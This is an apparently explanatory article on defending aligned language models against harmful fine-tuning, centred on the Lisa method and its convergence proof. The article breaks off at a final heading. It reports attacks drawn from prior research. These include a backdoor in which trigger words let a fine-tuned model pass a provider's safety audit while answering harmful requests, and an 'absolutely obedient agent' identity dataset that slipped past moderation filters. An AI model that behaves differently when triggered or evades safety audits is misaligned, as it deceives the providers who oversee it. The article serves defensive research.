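# Alternating optimisation and proximal constraints as defences against harmful fine-tuning

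## How fine-tuning weakens safety training and how a defence is judged

Harmful fine-tuning is further training of an aligned language model, one that already refuses harmful requests, on data that weakens its safety behaviour. The person supplying the data may not intend this. The problem most affects companies that sell fine-tuning as a service, because customers change the model and the company then runs it on its own servers. One family of defences changes how the company trains on the customer's data, by alternating between blocks of training on safety examples and on the customer's examples. Each block includes a penalty for moving the model far from where the previous block ended. The central method of this family is Lisa, short for lazy safety alignment, which Huang, Hu and colleagues presented in *Lisa* (2024).

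### The service and the threat

The provider starts with a model pre-trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then aligns it. In the set-up that Huang and colleagues study, the provider does this by training the model on alignment data, which pairs harmful requests with safe answers. A customer then uploads user data, which are examples of the task the model should do, and the provider trains the model on them and serves the result. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with fifty. The customer picks a base model and, some minutes or hours after uploading a file, receives a name for calling the customised model. The provider keeps the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's behaviour.

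OpenAI is closing this service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Other providers still offer fine-tuning. Google Cloud documents it for its Gemini 2.5 models, and AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists several of Amazon's Nova models.

In the threat model, which sets out what attacker and defender can each do, the customer controls the data and little else, while the provider controls the training. A share p of the customer's data, called the harmful ratio, is harmful, and the remaining 1 − p is ordinary task data. The provider cannot easily tell the two apart. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian et al., 2026) assumes the same division of control and lets p go up to 1, where every example is harmful. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition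 Numbers* (2026) separately treats attackers who hold the weights. These attackers run the training themselves, so they can leave out any defence that works by changing it.

### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), ordinary training on example answers, the loss is low when the model gives high probability to the answers in the data. Write w for the weights, xᵢ for the i-th prompt and aᵢ for the answer the customer wants. The loss over m examples is then

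L(w) = −Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | xᵢ; w), summed from i = 1 to m.

The gradient ∇L(w) gives one slope per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A training step computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and moves every weight a little way downhill,

w ← w − η∇L(w),

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. (Optimisers in practical use, such as AdamW, rescale the move for each weight, but the principle is the same.) One pass through the data is an epoch. In the Lisa paper's standard run, 5,000 examples in batches of five over 20 epochs come to 20,000 steps.

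Updating all of a model's several billion weights takes a lot of compute, so the Lisa experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each large weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, so that the model computes with W + BA. B and A are thin matrices, together called an adapter, and the dimension they share, the rank, is small. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries; at rank 8, the value in the Lisa paper, B and A together have 65,536. According to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, LoRA is cheaper and needs less data, but full fine-tuning can reach higher quality. Huang and colleagues train one adapter for alignment, merge it into the model, and then train a second one on the user data.

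The loss L(w) covers only the customer's examples, so a training step can lower it while overwriting what the model learned earlier, including when to refuse. Neural networks that learn one task after another tend to lose the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The problem is worse if some of the examples are harmful answers, because training on them directly teaches the model to comply with harmful requests.

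### How little data it takes

In the standard reference, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two aligned chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on harmful requests with harmful answers. They then gave each model 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. Fine-tuning on ten examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than 20 cents. Llama's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples (five training steps) and to 80.0% with a hundred.

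Another ten examples contained nothing toxic. They trained the model to identify as an absolutely obedient agent and to begin its replies to harmless requests with a set statement of compliance. After ten epochs, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate under the same identity prompt had risen from 0% to 87.3%. Ordinary data also made the model more harmful, but by less. One epoch on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8%, and one epoch on Dolly, a similar set, raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. Qi and colleagues suggest catastrophic forgetting and an inherent tension between helpfulness and harmlessness as possible causes.

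Newer models have not proved more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) trained five models from the Phi, Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 300 harmful pairs for 20 epochs. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to between 0.3% and 8.7% of harmful prompts. Afterwards, they did so for 96% to 97%. The training pairs and test prompts both came from HEx-PHI, which probably makes the attack look more effective than it is. The undefended models also did badly on other test sets, with average harmful scores of 85% on HarmBench, 75% on SORRY-Bench and 41% on BeaverTails.

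Recent studies agree that fine-tuning on benign data weakens safety, but they differ considerably on how much. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that one epoch on Dolly substantially raised harmfulness scores, to 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.22 for the larger Qwen2.5-32B on a scale from 0 to 1. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, weakened safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Huang and colleagues saw almost no effect. Their aligned model's harmful score rose only from 33.9 to 34.6 after training on a subset of Alpaca that other researchers had picked out as especially damaging. Their learning rate was 0.00001, against 0.0005 in the Dolly runs, which may explain part of the gap, since Qi and colleagues had found that higher learning rates generally do more harm. Their model also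 had less safety to lose, because it already failed on about a third of harmful requests before fine-tuning.

Huang and colleagues add measurements at mixed ratios of harmful to harmless data, which are closer to what a provider would face than a purely harmful dataset. They aligned the non-chat version of Llama2-7B on 10,000 safe samples from BeaverTails, a public collection of requests with safe and unsafe answers. They then ran plain SFT on 5,000 examples. Most came from SST-2, where the task is to label a sentence from a film review as positive or negative, and a share p were unsafe BeaverTails samples.

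| Harmful ratio p | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.6 | 95.30 |
| 0.05 | 49.1 | 95.30 |
| 0.1 | 51.6 | 94.95 |
| 0.2 | 52.5 | 95.76 |
| 0.3 | 53.6 | 95.30 |
| 0.5 | 52.2 | 90.94 |
| 1 | 52.6 | 20.87 |

Making 5% of the data harmful (250 examples) raises the harmful score by 14.5 points, which the paper's text rounds up to "over 15%", and larger shares raise it little further. Task accuracy is identical in the first two rows and can't be used to detect the damage until harmful examples make up half of the data. Nearly all of the increase in harmful score has already occurred at much lower values of p. The loss on the alignment data rises with p, which fits the forgetting explanation.

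### Why filtering and testing are not enough

Providers screen uploaded training data. On Azure, Microsoft rejects a fine-tuning job when an automatic check finds harmful content. How well this works depends on the checker. Qi and colleagues tested three moderation tools on 100 openly harmful examples, and the best one flagged 27% of the answers. GPT-4, acting as judge, flagged all 100 examples, but neither it nor the three tools flagged any of the obedient-agent examples. The BeaverTails moderation model that Huang and colleagues tried as a filter misses 7.71% of harmful data. On their 5,000-example dataset, it would let through about 39 harmful examples if 10% of the data were harmful (p = 0.1) and about 310 if 80% were (p = 0.8).

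A provider can also test the finished model. OpenAI checks each one on 13 categories of harm and blocks it from deployment if too many answers in a category fail. Qi and colleagues showed how an attacker might evade such an audit. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples with three trigger words added to each request, together with 100 refusals of requests without the trigger. The resulting model's harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the plain test requests and 63.3% with the trigger words added. Audits can also fail honest customers, because they can only reject a model. A customer whose harmless data happens to weaken the model's refusals is left with no model and no obvious way to fix the data.

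*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by when they act. Defences applied before fine-tuning make the aligned model harder to corrupt, those applied during it change or constrain the training, and those applied after it detect and repair damage. Alternating optimisation with a proximal penalty acts during fine-tuning.

Qi and colleagues tested a simple defence, mixing safety examples into the user data. Adding 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning from 91.8% to 23.0%. That is a large gain for very little work, but the rate was still far above the 1.8% measured before fine-tuning. The gain was smaller on Alpaca, where 1,000 safety examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 22.1%.

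### What to measure

The harmful score is the percentage of answers to unseen harmful requests that a moderation model flags as unsafe, so lower is better. Huang and colleagues use 1,000 test requests from BeaverTails and the moderation model released with that collection. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) describes a version of the procedure with 700 requests. The moderation model gives each answer a probability for every category of harm, and the answer counts as unsafe if the highest probability exceeds 0.4.

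Attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an answer the judge classifies as harmful, measures much the same thing as harmful score. Papers differ in their requests, judges and cut-offs, so results are comparable only within one protocol. A harmful score of 35 in one paper and an attack success rate of 5% in another are little evidence of which model is safer.

A low harmful score does not necessarily mean that the model refuses harmful requests. In the Lisa paper, a Llama2-7B that never went through alignment scored 24.1 after fine-tuning on clean SST-2 data, about ten points lower than the aligned model after the same training. The paper does not explain this, but perhaps an unaligned model tuned on one-word sentiment labels produces too little text for the moderation model to flag.

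Task accuracy measures how well the model does the customer's task after fine-tuning. For SST-2 it is the percentage of 872 test sentences that the model labels correctly, and for GSM8K it is the percentage of 1,000 problems for which the model's final answer is right. AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, is open-ended and has no single right answer, so Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the outputs and counted how often the model beat an older OpenAI model.

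Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. Li and colleagues class it as a departure from alignment, on a par with answering harmful requests. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tests for it by giving a model 300 ordinary Alpaca prompts and having GPT-5.4-mini judge the replies.

A defence has to do well on all of these measures because each is easy to satisfy alone. A provider that ignored the user data would keep the harmful score at its level after alignment, but the model would not learn the customer's task. A model trained with plain SFT reaches 95% accuracy on SST-2 but answers about half of harmful requests. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) therefore warns against judging a fine-tuned model only by its usefulness on the task.

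Over-refusal may not show up in either harmful score or task accuracy. A model that refuses anything faintly alarming gets a very low harmful score and can still label film reviews accurately, because they don't resemble requests for help with a crime. The fault appears only on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen process on a computer. The main comparisons in the Lisa paper report harmful score and task accuracy but do not test separately for over-refusal, so a model with a low harmful score there could in principle be over-refusing to some extent.

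## How alternating training with a proximal penalty works

If fine-tuning weakens safety because the model forgets its alignment, one remedy is to keep training it on alignment data while it learns the customer's task. Bi-State Optimization (BSO) does this by alternating between the alignment data and the customer's data, and Lisa adds a proximal penalty to BSO.

### The joint goal

Huang and colleagues write the goal as a sum of two losses:

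minimise f(w) + h(w) over the weights w.

Here f is the loss on the alignment data and h is the loss on the user data. Both are the ordinary SFT loss, averaged over examples in what follows. Plain SFT on the user data minimises only h.

The harmful examples remain part of h. With 5,000 user examples and a harmful ratio of 0.1, h falls when the model gets better at reproducing 500 harmful answers, while f falls when it gets better at answering the same kinds of request safely. A large model might lower both by memorising individual examples, but the two datasets still train it to respond to unseen requests in opposite ways. BSO and Lisa both rely on f to counteract the harmful examples instead of trying to find and remove them, so either method will probably give only partial protection.

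### One cycle of BSO

The direct way to lower f + h would be to draw a batch from each dataset at every step and follow the sum of the two gradients. BSO takes turns instead. Let w_t be the weights after t cycles, with w₀ the aligned model. Each cycle has two phases:

1. In the alignment phase, the provider starts from w_t and takes K1 training steps on alignment data. Call the result w̃_{t+1}.
2. In the user phase, the provider starts from w̃_{t+1} and takes K2 steps on user data. Call the result w_{t+1}.

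After T cycles, the provider serves w_T. Every cycle ends with the user phase, so the model trains last on the customer's examples.

By default, each cycle has 100 alignment steps (K1) and 900 user steps (K2). With batches of five, one cycle covers 500 alignment examples and 4,500 user examples. A run of 20,000 steps, the length of the standard SFT run, has 20 cycles, with 2,000 alignment steps (exactly one pass through the 10,000 alignment examples) and 18,000 user steps (18 passes through the 5,000 user examples).

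Huang and colleagues first tried 500 steps in each phase. The trouble with an equal split is that half of the computing goes into something the customer did not order, so a provider would like K1 to be small. But a small K1 changes what BSO optimises. If the weights move only a little during a cycle, the gradients stay roughly constant, and the total change over the cycle is about

−η(K1∇f(w_t) + K2∇h(w_t)).

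With 100 alignment steps to every 900 user steps, the user gradient counts nine times as much as the alignment gradient, so BSO is closer to minimising f + 9h than f + h, although AdamW's rescaling alters the exact ratio. Over 900 steps the weights may also move far enough for the approximation to fail. Huang and colleagues call this excess drift and suspect it is the main reason BSO protects poorly when K1 is small.

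### One cycle of Lisa

Lisa keeps the two phases and adds a proximal penalty to each. The alignment phase now looks for

w̃_{t+1} = argmin f(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w_t‖²,

and the user phase for

w_{t+1} = argmin h(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w̃_{t+1}‖²,

where argmin means the weights that make the expression smallest. The term ‖w − w_t‖² is the squared distance between the current weights and a saved copy, which one gets by squaring the difference for each weight and adding up the squares. The saved copy is the anchor, and ρ, the proximal strength, sets how heavily distance from it counts. The default is ρ = 1, and ρ = 0 gives back plain BSO.

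The anchor changes at every switch between phases. During the alignment phase, it is w_t, the weights at the end of the previous user phase. The provider saves the weights at the end of the alignment phase, w̃_{t+1}, and uses them as the anchor for the user phase that follows. The weights from that user phase then become the anchor for the next alignment phase. Over many cycles, the model can therefore move far from its starting weights, as long as it moves only a short distance in each phase.

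In practice the provider does not solve either problem exactly, as the convergence proof assumes, but takes K1 or K2 steps towards the solution. The penalty adds ρ(w − anchor) to the gradient, so a step in the user phase becomes

w ← w − η[∇h(w) + ρ(w − w̃_{t+1})].

At the first step of a phase, the weights equal the anchor and the penalty's gradient is zero. The gradient then grows in proportion to the distance from the anchor. Suppose the user loss has a steady slope of 0.001 with respect to one weight. At ρ = 1, the penalty cancels that slope once the weight is 0.001 away from its anchor. AdamW moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step as long as the slope keeps its sign. The learning rate here is 0.00001, so the weight reaches that distance after about 100 of the 900 steps. At ρ = 10, the penalty cancels the slope at a distance of only 0.0001.

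A model with a single weight w illustrates the effect of the moving anchor. Let the alignment loss be f(w) = w²/2, with its minimum at 0, and the user loss be h(w) = (w − 1)²/2, with its minimum at 1. Their sum is lowest at 0.5. The aligned model starts at 0, and each phase runs until it reaches its minimum. In BSO, every user phase ends at 1, erasing the effect of the alignment phase before it. In Lisa with ρ = 1, the first alignment phase stays at 0 and the first user phase ends at 0.5. The second alignment phase ends at 0.25 and the second user phase at 0.625. After a few more cycles, the weight alternates between 1/3 at the end of each alignment phase and 2/3 at the end of each user phase.

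Raising ρ to 10 narrows the swing to between 0.48 and 0.52, very near the joint minimum, but the weight takes longer to reach that range. At ρ = 100, it reaches only 0.17 after 20 cycles. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' remark that an infinitely large ρ would return the initial aligned model.

### The penalty's origin in federated learning

The proximal penalty is much older than Lisa. Its best-known use in machine learning is probably FedProx, which Li, Sahu and colleagues proposed in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* (2018). In federated learning, many devices or institutions each train a copy of a shared model on their own private data, and a server averages the copies. When the datasets differ, long training makes the copies diverge from one another, and the averaged model may fit none of the datasets well. FedProx adds a penalty to each copy's loss based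 on its distance from the server's latest averaged model.

Lisa applies the same idea to two datasets that belong, in effect, to the provider and the customer. But it trains a single copy of the model, alternating between the datasets, so there are no copies to average. Huang and colleagues also note that the penalty has been used in meta-learning, where a model learns from many tasks how to learn new ones quickly, and in compressing neural networks.

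### How this differs from mixing in safety examples

A simpler defence, which Qi and colleagues tested, is to mix safety examples into the user data. Huang and colleagues attribute this approach to SafeInstr, by Bianchi and colleagues (2023), and to VLGuard, which Zong and colleagues (2024) designed for models that take images as well as text. Both are forms of replay, that is, training again on earlier data so that the model does not forget it.

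For their VLGuard baseline, Huang and colleagues add 1,000 alignment examples to the 5,000 user examples. One example in six is then a safety example, and about 60% of batches of five contain at least one. Under Lisa's default, the model instead trains for 900 steps without any of the provider's safety examples, then for 100 steps on only those examples.

Over a whole run, the two recipes are more alike than this suggests. By the approximation used above for BSO, mixing at one in six amounts to minimising f + 5h, while BSO at 100/900 amounts to minimising f + 9h. So alternation does not in itself give safety more weight, and at these settings it gives safety less. But alternation does provide a natural anchor for a penalty. At each switch, the current weights have just been trained on the other dataset, and penalising movement away from them protects some of what that training achieved. Mixed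 training has no switches, so a penalty there would need an anchor chosen in some other way.

The recipes in the Lisa paper also differ in how many safety examples they use. The VLGuard baseline repeats the same 1,000 examples in every epoch, while BSO and Lisa draw on 10,000 and, at the default allocation, go through them about once. Huang and colleagues gave VLGuard fewer examples to keep the amount of computing equal, but as a result, comparing VLGuard with Lisa does not isolate the effect of alternating or of the penalty.

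### How this differs from a fixed anchor

The provider could also drop the alignment data and keep only a penalty. It saves the aligned weights w_align once, before fine-tuning, then minimises h(w) plus a penalty on ‖w − w_align‖² throughout. Huang and colleagues use this as a baseline and call it EWC, after elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017.

The name is a little misleading. Original EWC does not treat all weights alike. Its penalty is

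(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²,

where wᵢ* is the value of the i-th weight after the first task, λ sets the overall strength, and Fᵢ estimates how much that weight matters to the first task. To get Fᵢ, one measures how steeply the log-probability of the model's answers on the first task changes with the weight, squares the slope and averages over examples. A weight with a small Fᵢ can move almost freely, while one with a large Fᵢ stays near its old value. The version that Huang and colleagues describe leaves out Fᵢ, which makes it an ordinary L2 penalty, the same for every weight. EWC proper might leave the model more room to learn the task.

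The one-weight model shows the difference between a fixed and a moving anchor. The table gives the weight after 20 cycles of Lisa and the final weight after training on h with a fixed anchor at 0. Training on the user data alone would give a weight of 1, and the joint minimum is at 0.5.

| ρ | Lisa | Fixed anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

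With a fixed anchor, a stronger penalty always keeps the model closer to the aligned one and further from the customer's task. One value of ρ (here 1) gives the joint minimum, but the method has no way to find it because training doesn't use f. Lisa reaches a compromise between the two datasets over a wider range of ρ because the alignment phases keep supplying the gradient of f. It behaves like a fixed anchor only when ρ is so large that 20 cycles are too few to reach this compromise. The numbers in the table illustrate the mechanism but don't predict actual accuracy, because real models have billions of weights and many of the changes that help with the customer's task may not harm safety.

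### What the distance measures under LoRA

The formulas treat w as a plain list of weights. But with LoRA, as in the Lisa experiments, training changes only the factors B and A of the correction BA. So there are two distances that the penalty could use. One compares the factors with their saved values,

‖B − B₀‖² + ‖A − A₀‖²,

and the other compares the products,

‖BA − B₀A₀‖²,

which is the distance between the full weights.

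These can differ greatly. *HRP* (2025), a study of how to initialise LoRA, notes that the fine-tuned model's performance depends on the product of B and A. If B and A are single numbers, 1 and 2, changing them to 2 and 1 leaves the product at 2, so the model is the same, yet the factor distance is 2. From the original values, increasing B by 0.5 raises the product by 1, while increasing A by 0.5 raises it by only 0.5, although both changes carry the same factor penalty. The mismatch exists from the start of training, because LoRA usually begins with one factor at zero and the other random. While the first is zero, changes to the other incur a factor penalty but have no effect on the model.

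Two recent papers examine this for related penalties. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) compares an EWC penalty on the two factors with one on the full weights and shows that they differ except in special cases, such as when only one factor changes. It argues for penalising the full weights because that distance better reflects which parameters matter. *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* (2026) examines weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, much like a proximal penalty anchored there. Multiplying each factor by 1 − ηλ per step, where λ is the decay strength, multiplies their product by (1 − ηλ)², so the product shrinks at close to twice the intended rate.

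Huang and colleagues do not specify which distance they use, but they write that the penalty's extra computation depends on the number of trainable parameters. Under LoRA, those are the entries of B and A, which suggests the factor distance. If so, ρ = 1 is specific to one adapter configuration. A provider who changed the rank, the initial scale of the factors or the scaling of their product would probably have to tune ρ again, and one who moved to full fine-tuning certainly should. Neither distance measures how much the model's answers change, which is why some other defences penalise changes in its outputs instead.

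### What it costs the provider

Huang and colleagues timed 1,000 training steps with each method and recorded the memory used on the graphics processor (GPU).

| Method | Time per 1,000 steps | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 115.53 s | 47.97 GB |
| Mixing (VLGuard) | about 122 s | 48.48 GB |
| BSO | 119.22 s | 50.85 GB |
| Lisa | 125.11 s | 51.11 GB |

Lisa takes 8.3% more time and 3.14 GB more memory than SFT. Huang and colleagues attribute the extra memory to the saved anchor, but BSO, which has no penalty, already needs 2.88 GB more than SFT, so the penalty seems to account for only about 0.26 GB. A second copy of a 7-billion-parameter model would take around 14 GB at two bytes per weight, so the anchor is presumably a copy of the adapter alone. Neither the time for computing the penalty nor the memory for the anchor grows with the size of the customer's dataset.

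For a run of 20,000 steps, an 8.3% increase lengthens training from 38.5 minutes to about 42. This compares equal numbers of steps, but Lisa uses a tenth of its steps for alignment data. Training on the customer's data for the full 20,000 steps would require about 22,200 steps in total and take roughly 20% longer than SFT. With an equal split between the phases, it would take more than twice as long, which is why there is interest in making a small K1 work.

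The provider incurs this overhead again for every customer. Huang and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their method, because a defence applied during the original alignment incurs its overhead once and then covers every later fine-tuning job. They generally consider such defences more desirable for efficiency and security, though technically harder. Lisa can also be combined with them, since it leaves the alignment stage unchanged.

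Lisa also needs an alignment set for each job, which is easy to supply for a company that aligned the model itself and kept the data. A company that hosts another developer's model may have to put together its own set. The Lisa experiments do not cover that case, because they reuse the same 10,000 examples that aligned the model. They also do not cover models aligned by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. Huang and colleagues describe RLHF as the leading alignment technique but lacked the resources to test Lisa with it. They ran their experiments on a workstation with an Nvidia H100 data-centre GPU and used open models of at most 7 billion parameters, so the time and memory figures indicate relative overhead at that scale and may not carry over to a large commercial service.

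## What the convergence proof shows and what it assumes

Huang and colleagues support Lisa with a convergence theorem about the combined gradient

G_T = ‖∇f(w̃_T) + ∇h(w_T)‖,

which adds the slope of the alignment loss at the end of the T-th alignment phase to the slope of the user loss at the end of the T-th user phase. Under certain conditions, G_T goes to zero as the number of cycles grows. They draw two conclusions from this. One is that Lisa approaches a stationary point of f + h, meaning a point where the gradient is zero, as it is at a minimum. The other is that the proximal penalty is necessary for good convergence. The theorem itself holds up once one corrects some errors in its proof, but the first conclusion is true only approximately and the second does not follow.

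### The assumptions

The losses must be bounded below, so that training cannot lower them forever. Huang and colleagues derive this from the weaker condition that the losses are "proper" and "closed". The derivation fails, because f(w) = w is proper and closed but has no lower bound. This does not affect the result, because the SFT loss is minus the logarithm of a probability and so never goes below zero.

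The losses must also be L-smooth. This means that there is a number L with

‖∇f(w) − ∇f(w′)‖ ≤ L‖w − w′‖ for all w and w′,

and likewise for h. L caps the curvature, that is, how quickly the slope can change as the weights move. With LoRA this assumption fails if one takes it literally. Let the factors B and A be single numbers b and a, and let the loss be log(1 + e^(−ab)), the standard loss for a yes-or-no prediction that depends on their product. At a = 0, the curvature in the direction of a is b²/4, which exceeds any fixed L once b is large enough. One can usually still find an L that works inside a bounded region, and the proof goes through if training stays in that region. But this L depends on the region, and Huang and colleagues do not estimate it for any of their models.

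The third assumption is the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property. A smooth function g has it at a stationary point x*, with exponent θ (at least 0 and below 1) and constant c > 0, if

(g(x) − g(x*))^θ ≤ c(1 − θ)‖∇g(x)‖

for every x near x* at which g is slightly higher than at x*. In other words, the function cannot be almost flat while it is still well above its final level. The exponent measures how flat it is allowed to be. At its minimum, x² has θ = 1/2, while x⁴, which is much flatter near zero, has θ = 3/4.

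This is probably the safest of the assumptions. Attouch, Bolte and colleagues (2008), in *Proximal alternating minimization and projection methods for nonconvex problems*, recall a 1963 result of Łojasiewicz that every real-analytic function has the property, with θ between 1/2 and 1. (A function is real-analytic if it equals its own Taylor series near each point.) A language model built from exponentials, products and smooth activation functions has a real-analytic loss, provided its normalisation layers never divide by zero. The speed of convergence depends on the value of θ, which the result does not give.

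The proof also requires some subsequence of the pairs (w̃_t, w_t) to converge to a limit (w̃*, w*), called a cluster point. This holds whenever the weights stay bounded. They might not, because a loss such as log(1 + e^(−w)) has no minimum, so minimising it pushes w upwards without limit. Attouch and colleagues show that the weights stay bounded in problems of this form if, for one of the two losses, the weights at which it lies below any given value form a bounded set. Adding a little weight decay to the alignment loss alone would meet this condition.

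The last condition on the list is ρ > L. The loss can curve downwards by at most L in any direction, and the penalty curves upwards by ρ, so their sum curves upwards by at least ρ − L. Because ρ − L is positive, each phase has exactly one solution.

There is also an assumption that the list leaves out, which is that every phase reaches its solution exactly.

### How the potential falls

At an exact solution, the gradient of a phase's objective is zero. For one cycle this gives two equations:

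∇f(w̃_{t+1}) + ρ(w̃_{t+1} − w_t) = 0,

∇h(w_{t+1}) + ρ(w_{t+1} − w̃_{t+1}) = 0.

Adding them cancels w̃_{t+1} from the penalty terms and leaves

∇f(w̃_{t+1}) + ∇h(w_{t+1}) = ρ(w_t − w_{t+1}).

So the combined gradient is ρ times the distance between the ends of two consecutive user phases. Proving that the gradient goes to zero therefore requires proving that this distance goes to zero.

For that, Huang and colleagues define a potential,

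D(w̃, w) = f(w̃) + h(w) + (ρ/2)‖w̃ − w‖²,

which treats the two phases' weights as separate variables and charges for the distance between them. The alignment phase minimises D over w̃ with w fixed, and the user phase minimises it over w with w̃ fixed. Lisa with exact phases is therefore ordinary alternating minimisation of a single function, and D can never rise. This much is true for any positive ρ.

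The condition ρ > L adds a minimum size to the fall. If a function curves upwards by at least ρ − L everywhere, then moving from any point to its minimum lowers it by at least (ρ − L)/2 times the squared distance. Write D_t for the potential after t cycles. Applying this to both phases gives

D_t − D_{t+1} ≥ ((ρ − L)/2)(‖w_{t+1} − w_t‖² + ‖w̃_{t+1} − w̃_t‖²).

Since D cannot go below zero, the squared distances have a finite sum. The distances therefore shrink to zero, which makes G_T shrink to zero too.

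One can get a usable bound from this without the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property or a cluster point, although Huang and colleagues do not state it. After the first alignment phase, D is at most f(w₀) + h(w₀), the two losses of the aligned model before fine-tuning. Adding up the falls over T cycles shows that the smallest combined gradient among them is at most

ρ √(2(f(w₀) + h(w₀)) / ((ρ − L)T)).

To halve this bound, a provider has to run four times as many cycles.

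### The three rates

The Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property improves on that bound in the long run. Let r_t = D_t − D* be the residual, the amount by which the potential exceeds its limiting value D*. Under this property, a large residual implies a steep slope, and the phases reduce the potential by a large amount when the slope is steep. How quickly the residual vanishes depends on θ.

| Exponent θ | Residual r_T | Combined gradient G_T |
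|---|---|---|
| 0 | zero after finitely many cycles | zero after finitely many cycles |
| above 0, up to 1/2 | shrinks by at least a constant factor per cycle | bound shrinks by a constant factor per cycle |
| above 1/2, below 1 | at most of order T^(−1/(2θ−1)) | at most of order T^(−1/(4θ−2)) |

At θ = 3/4, for example, the bound on the combined gradient falls as 1/T, but as θ approaches 1 the rate slows to 1/√T, no faster than the simpler bound.

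The first row rarely applies to smooth losses. With θ = 0, the property requires the gradient to stay above some fixed size at all nearby points with a higher potential, but smoothness forces the gradient to shrink to zero near the cluster point. Both can hold only if no nearby point has a higher potential, as on a flat plateau. This is consistent with Łojasiewicz's range, which starts at 1/2.

### Errors in the recursion

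The derivation of the rates contains several mistakes, which also appear in Huang and colleagues' NeurIPS 2024 conference version. This section goes through the corrected argument first.

The user phase has just ended at w_t, so the gradient of D with respect to w is zero there. Its gradient with respect to w̃ is ∇f(w̃_t) + ρ(w̃_t − w_t), which the first optimality equation, taken one cycle earlier, reduces to ρ(w_{t−1} − w_t). Hence

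‖∇D(w̃_t, w_t)‖ = ρ‖w_t − w_{t−1}‖.

Putting this into the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz inequality and squaring gives

r_t^(2θ) ≤ c²(1 − θ)²ρ²‖w_t − w_{t−1}‖².

The descent inequality bounds the squared distance by 2(r_{t−1} − r_t)/(ρ − L). Combining the two, and moving the index forward by one, gives the recursion

r_t − r_{t+1} ≥ κ r_{t+1}^(2θ), where κ = (ρ − L)/(2ρ²c²(1 − θ)²).

Huang and colleagues have 2κ instead of κ because they drop the factor 1/2 from their own descent inequality. They also have r_t instead of r_{t+1} on the right-hand side, because they compute the gradient of D at (w̃_t, w_t) using the slopes of f and h at the next cycle's weights. Since the residual only shrinks, both errors make the inequality stronger than the argument justifies.

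The conclusions still hold, with different constants. For θ up to 1/2, once the residual is below 1, r^(2θ) is at least r, and the correct recursion gives r_{t+1} ≤ r_t/(1 + κ). The residual therefore still shrinks geometrically, but with a factor of 1/(1 + κ) instead of the published 1 − 2κ.

For θ above 1/2, the published argument compares the fall in r with an integral, which requires the earlier residual, r_t, on the right-hand side. Splitting the cycles into two groups repairs the argument without changing the power of T. In cycles where the residual falls by less than half, r_t and r_{t+1} differ by a factor of at most 2, so swapping them changes only a constant. In cycles where it falls by more than half, r^(1−2θ) grows by at least a fixed amount, which is all the argument requires.

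Some smaller errors are easier to fix:

- One line has the sign of r_t − r_{t−1} reversed, and the next bounds G_t by a multiple of √r_t where it should have √r_{t−1}.
- The theorem on cluster points allows ρ = L, but its proof gets nothing from the descent inequality in that case, since ρ − L is then zero.
- The proof that r_t goes to zero treats the squared length of a sum as no larger than the sum of the squared lengths, which is false in general. Here the continuity of D gives the same result directly.

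A more substantial gap is that the proof applies the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz inequality in every cycle, although the inequality holds only in a neighbourhood of the cluster point. For θ above 1/2, the theorem even claims its rate for all T > 0. The weights can leave the neighbourhood between terms of a subsequence that converges to the cluster point. Attouch and colleagues prove the missing step for a closely related algorithm. They show that once the weights are close enough to the cluster point and the residual is small enough, the remaining steps together are too short to leave the neighbourhood. Their argument requires a minimum decrease per cycle and a bound on the gradient in terms of the last step. Lisa satisfies both conditions when ρ > L, so the corrected rates hold from some cycle onwards. The whole sequence also converges, which is more than Huang and colleagues set out to prove.

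### How the bound depends on ρ

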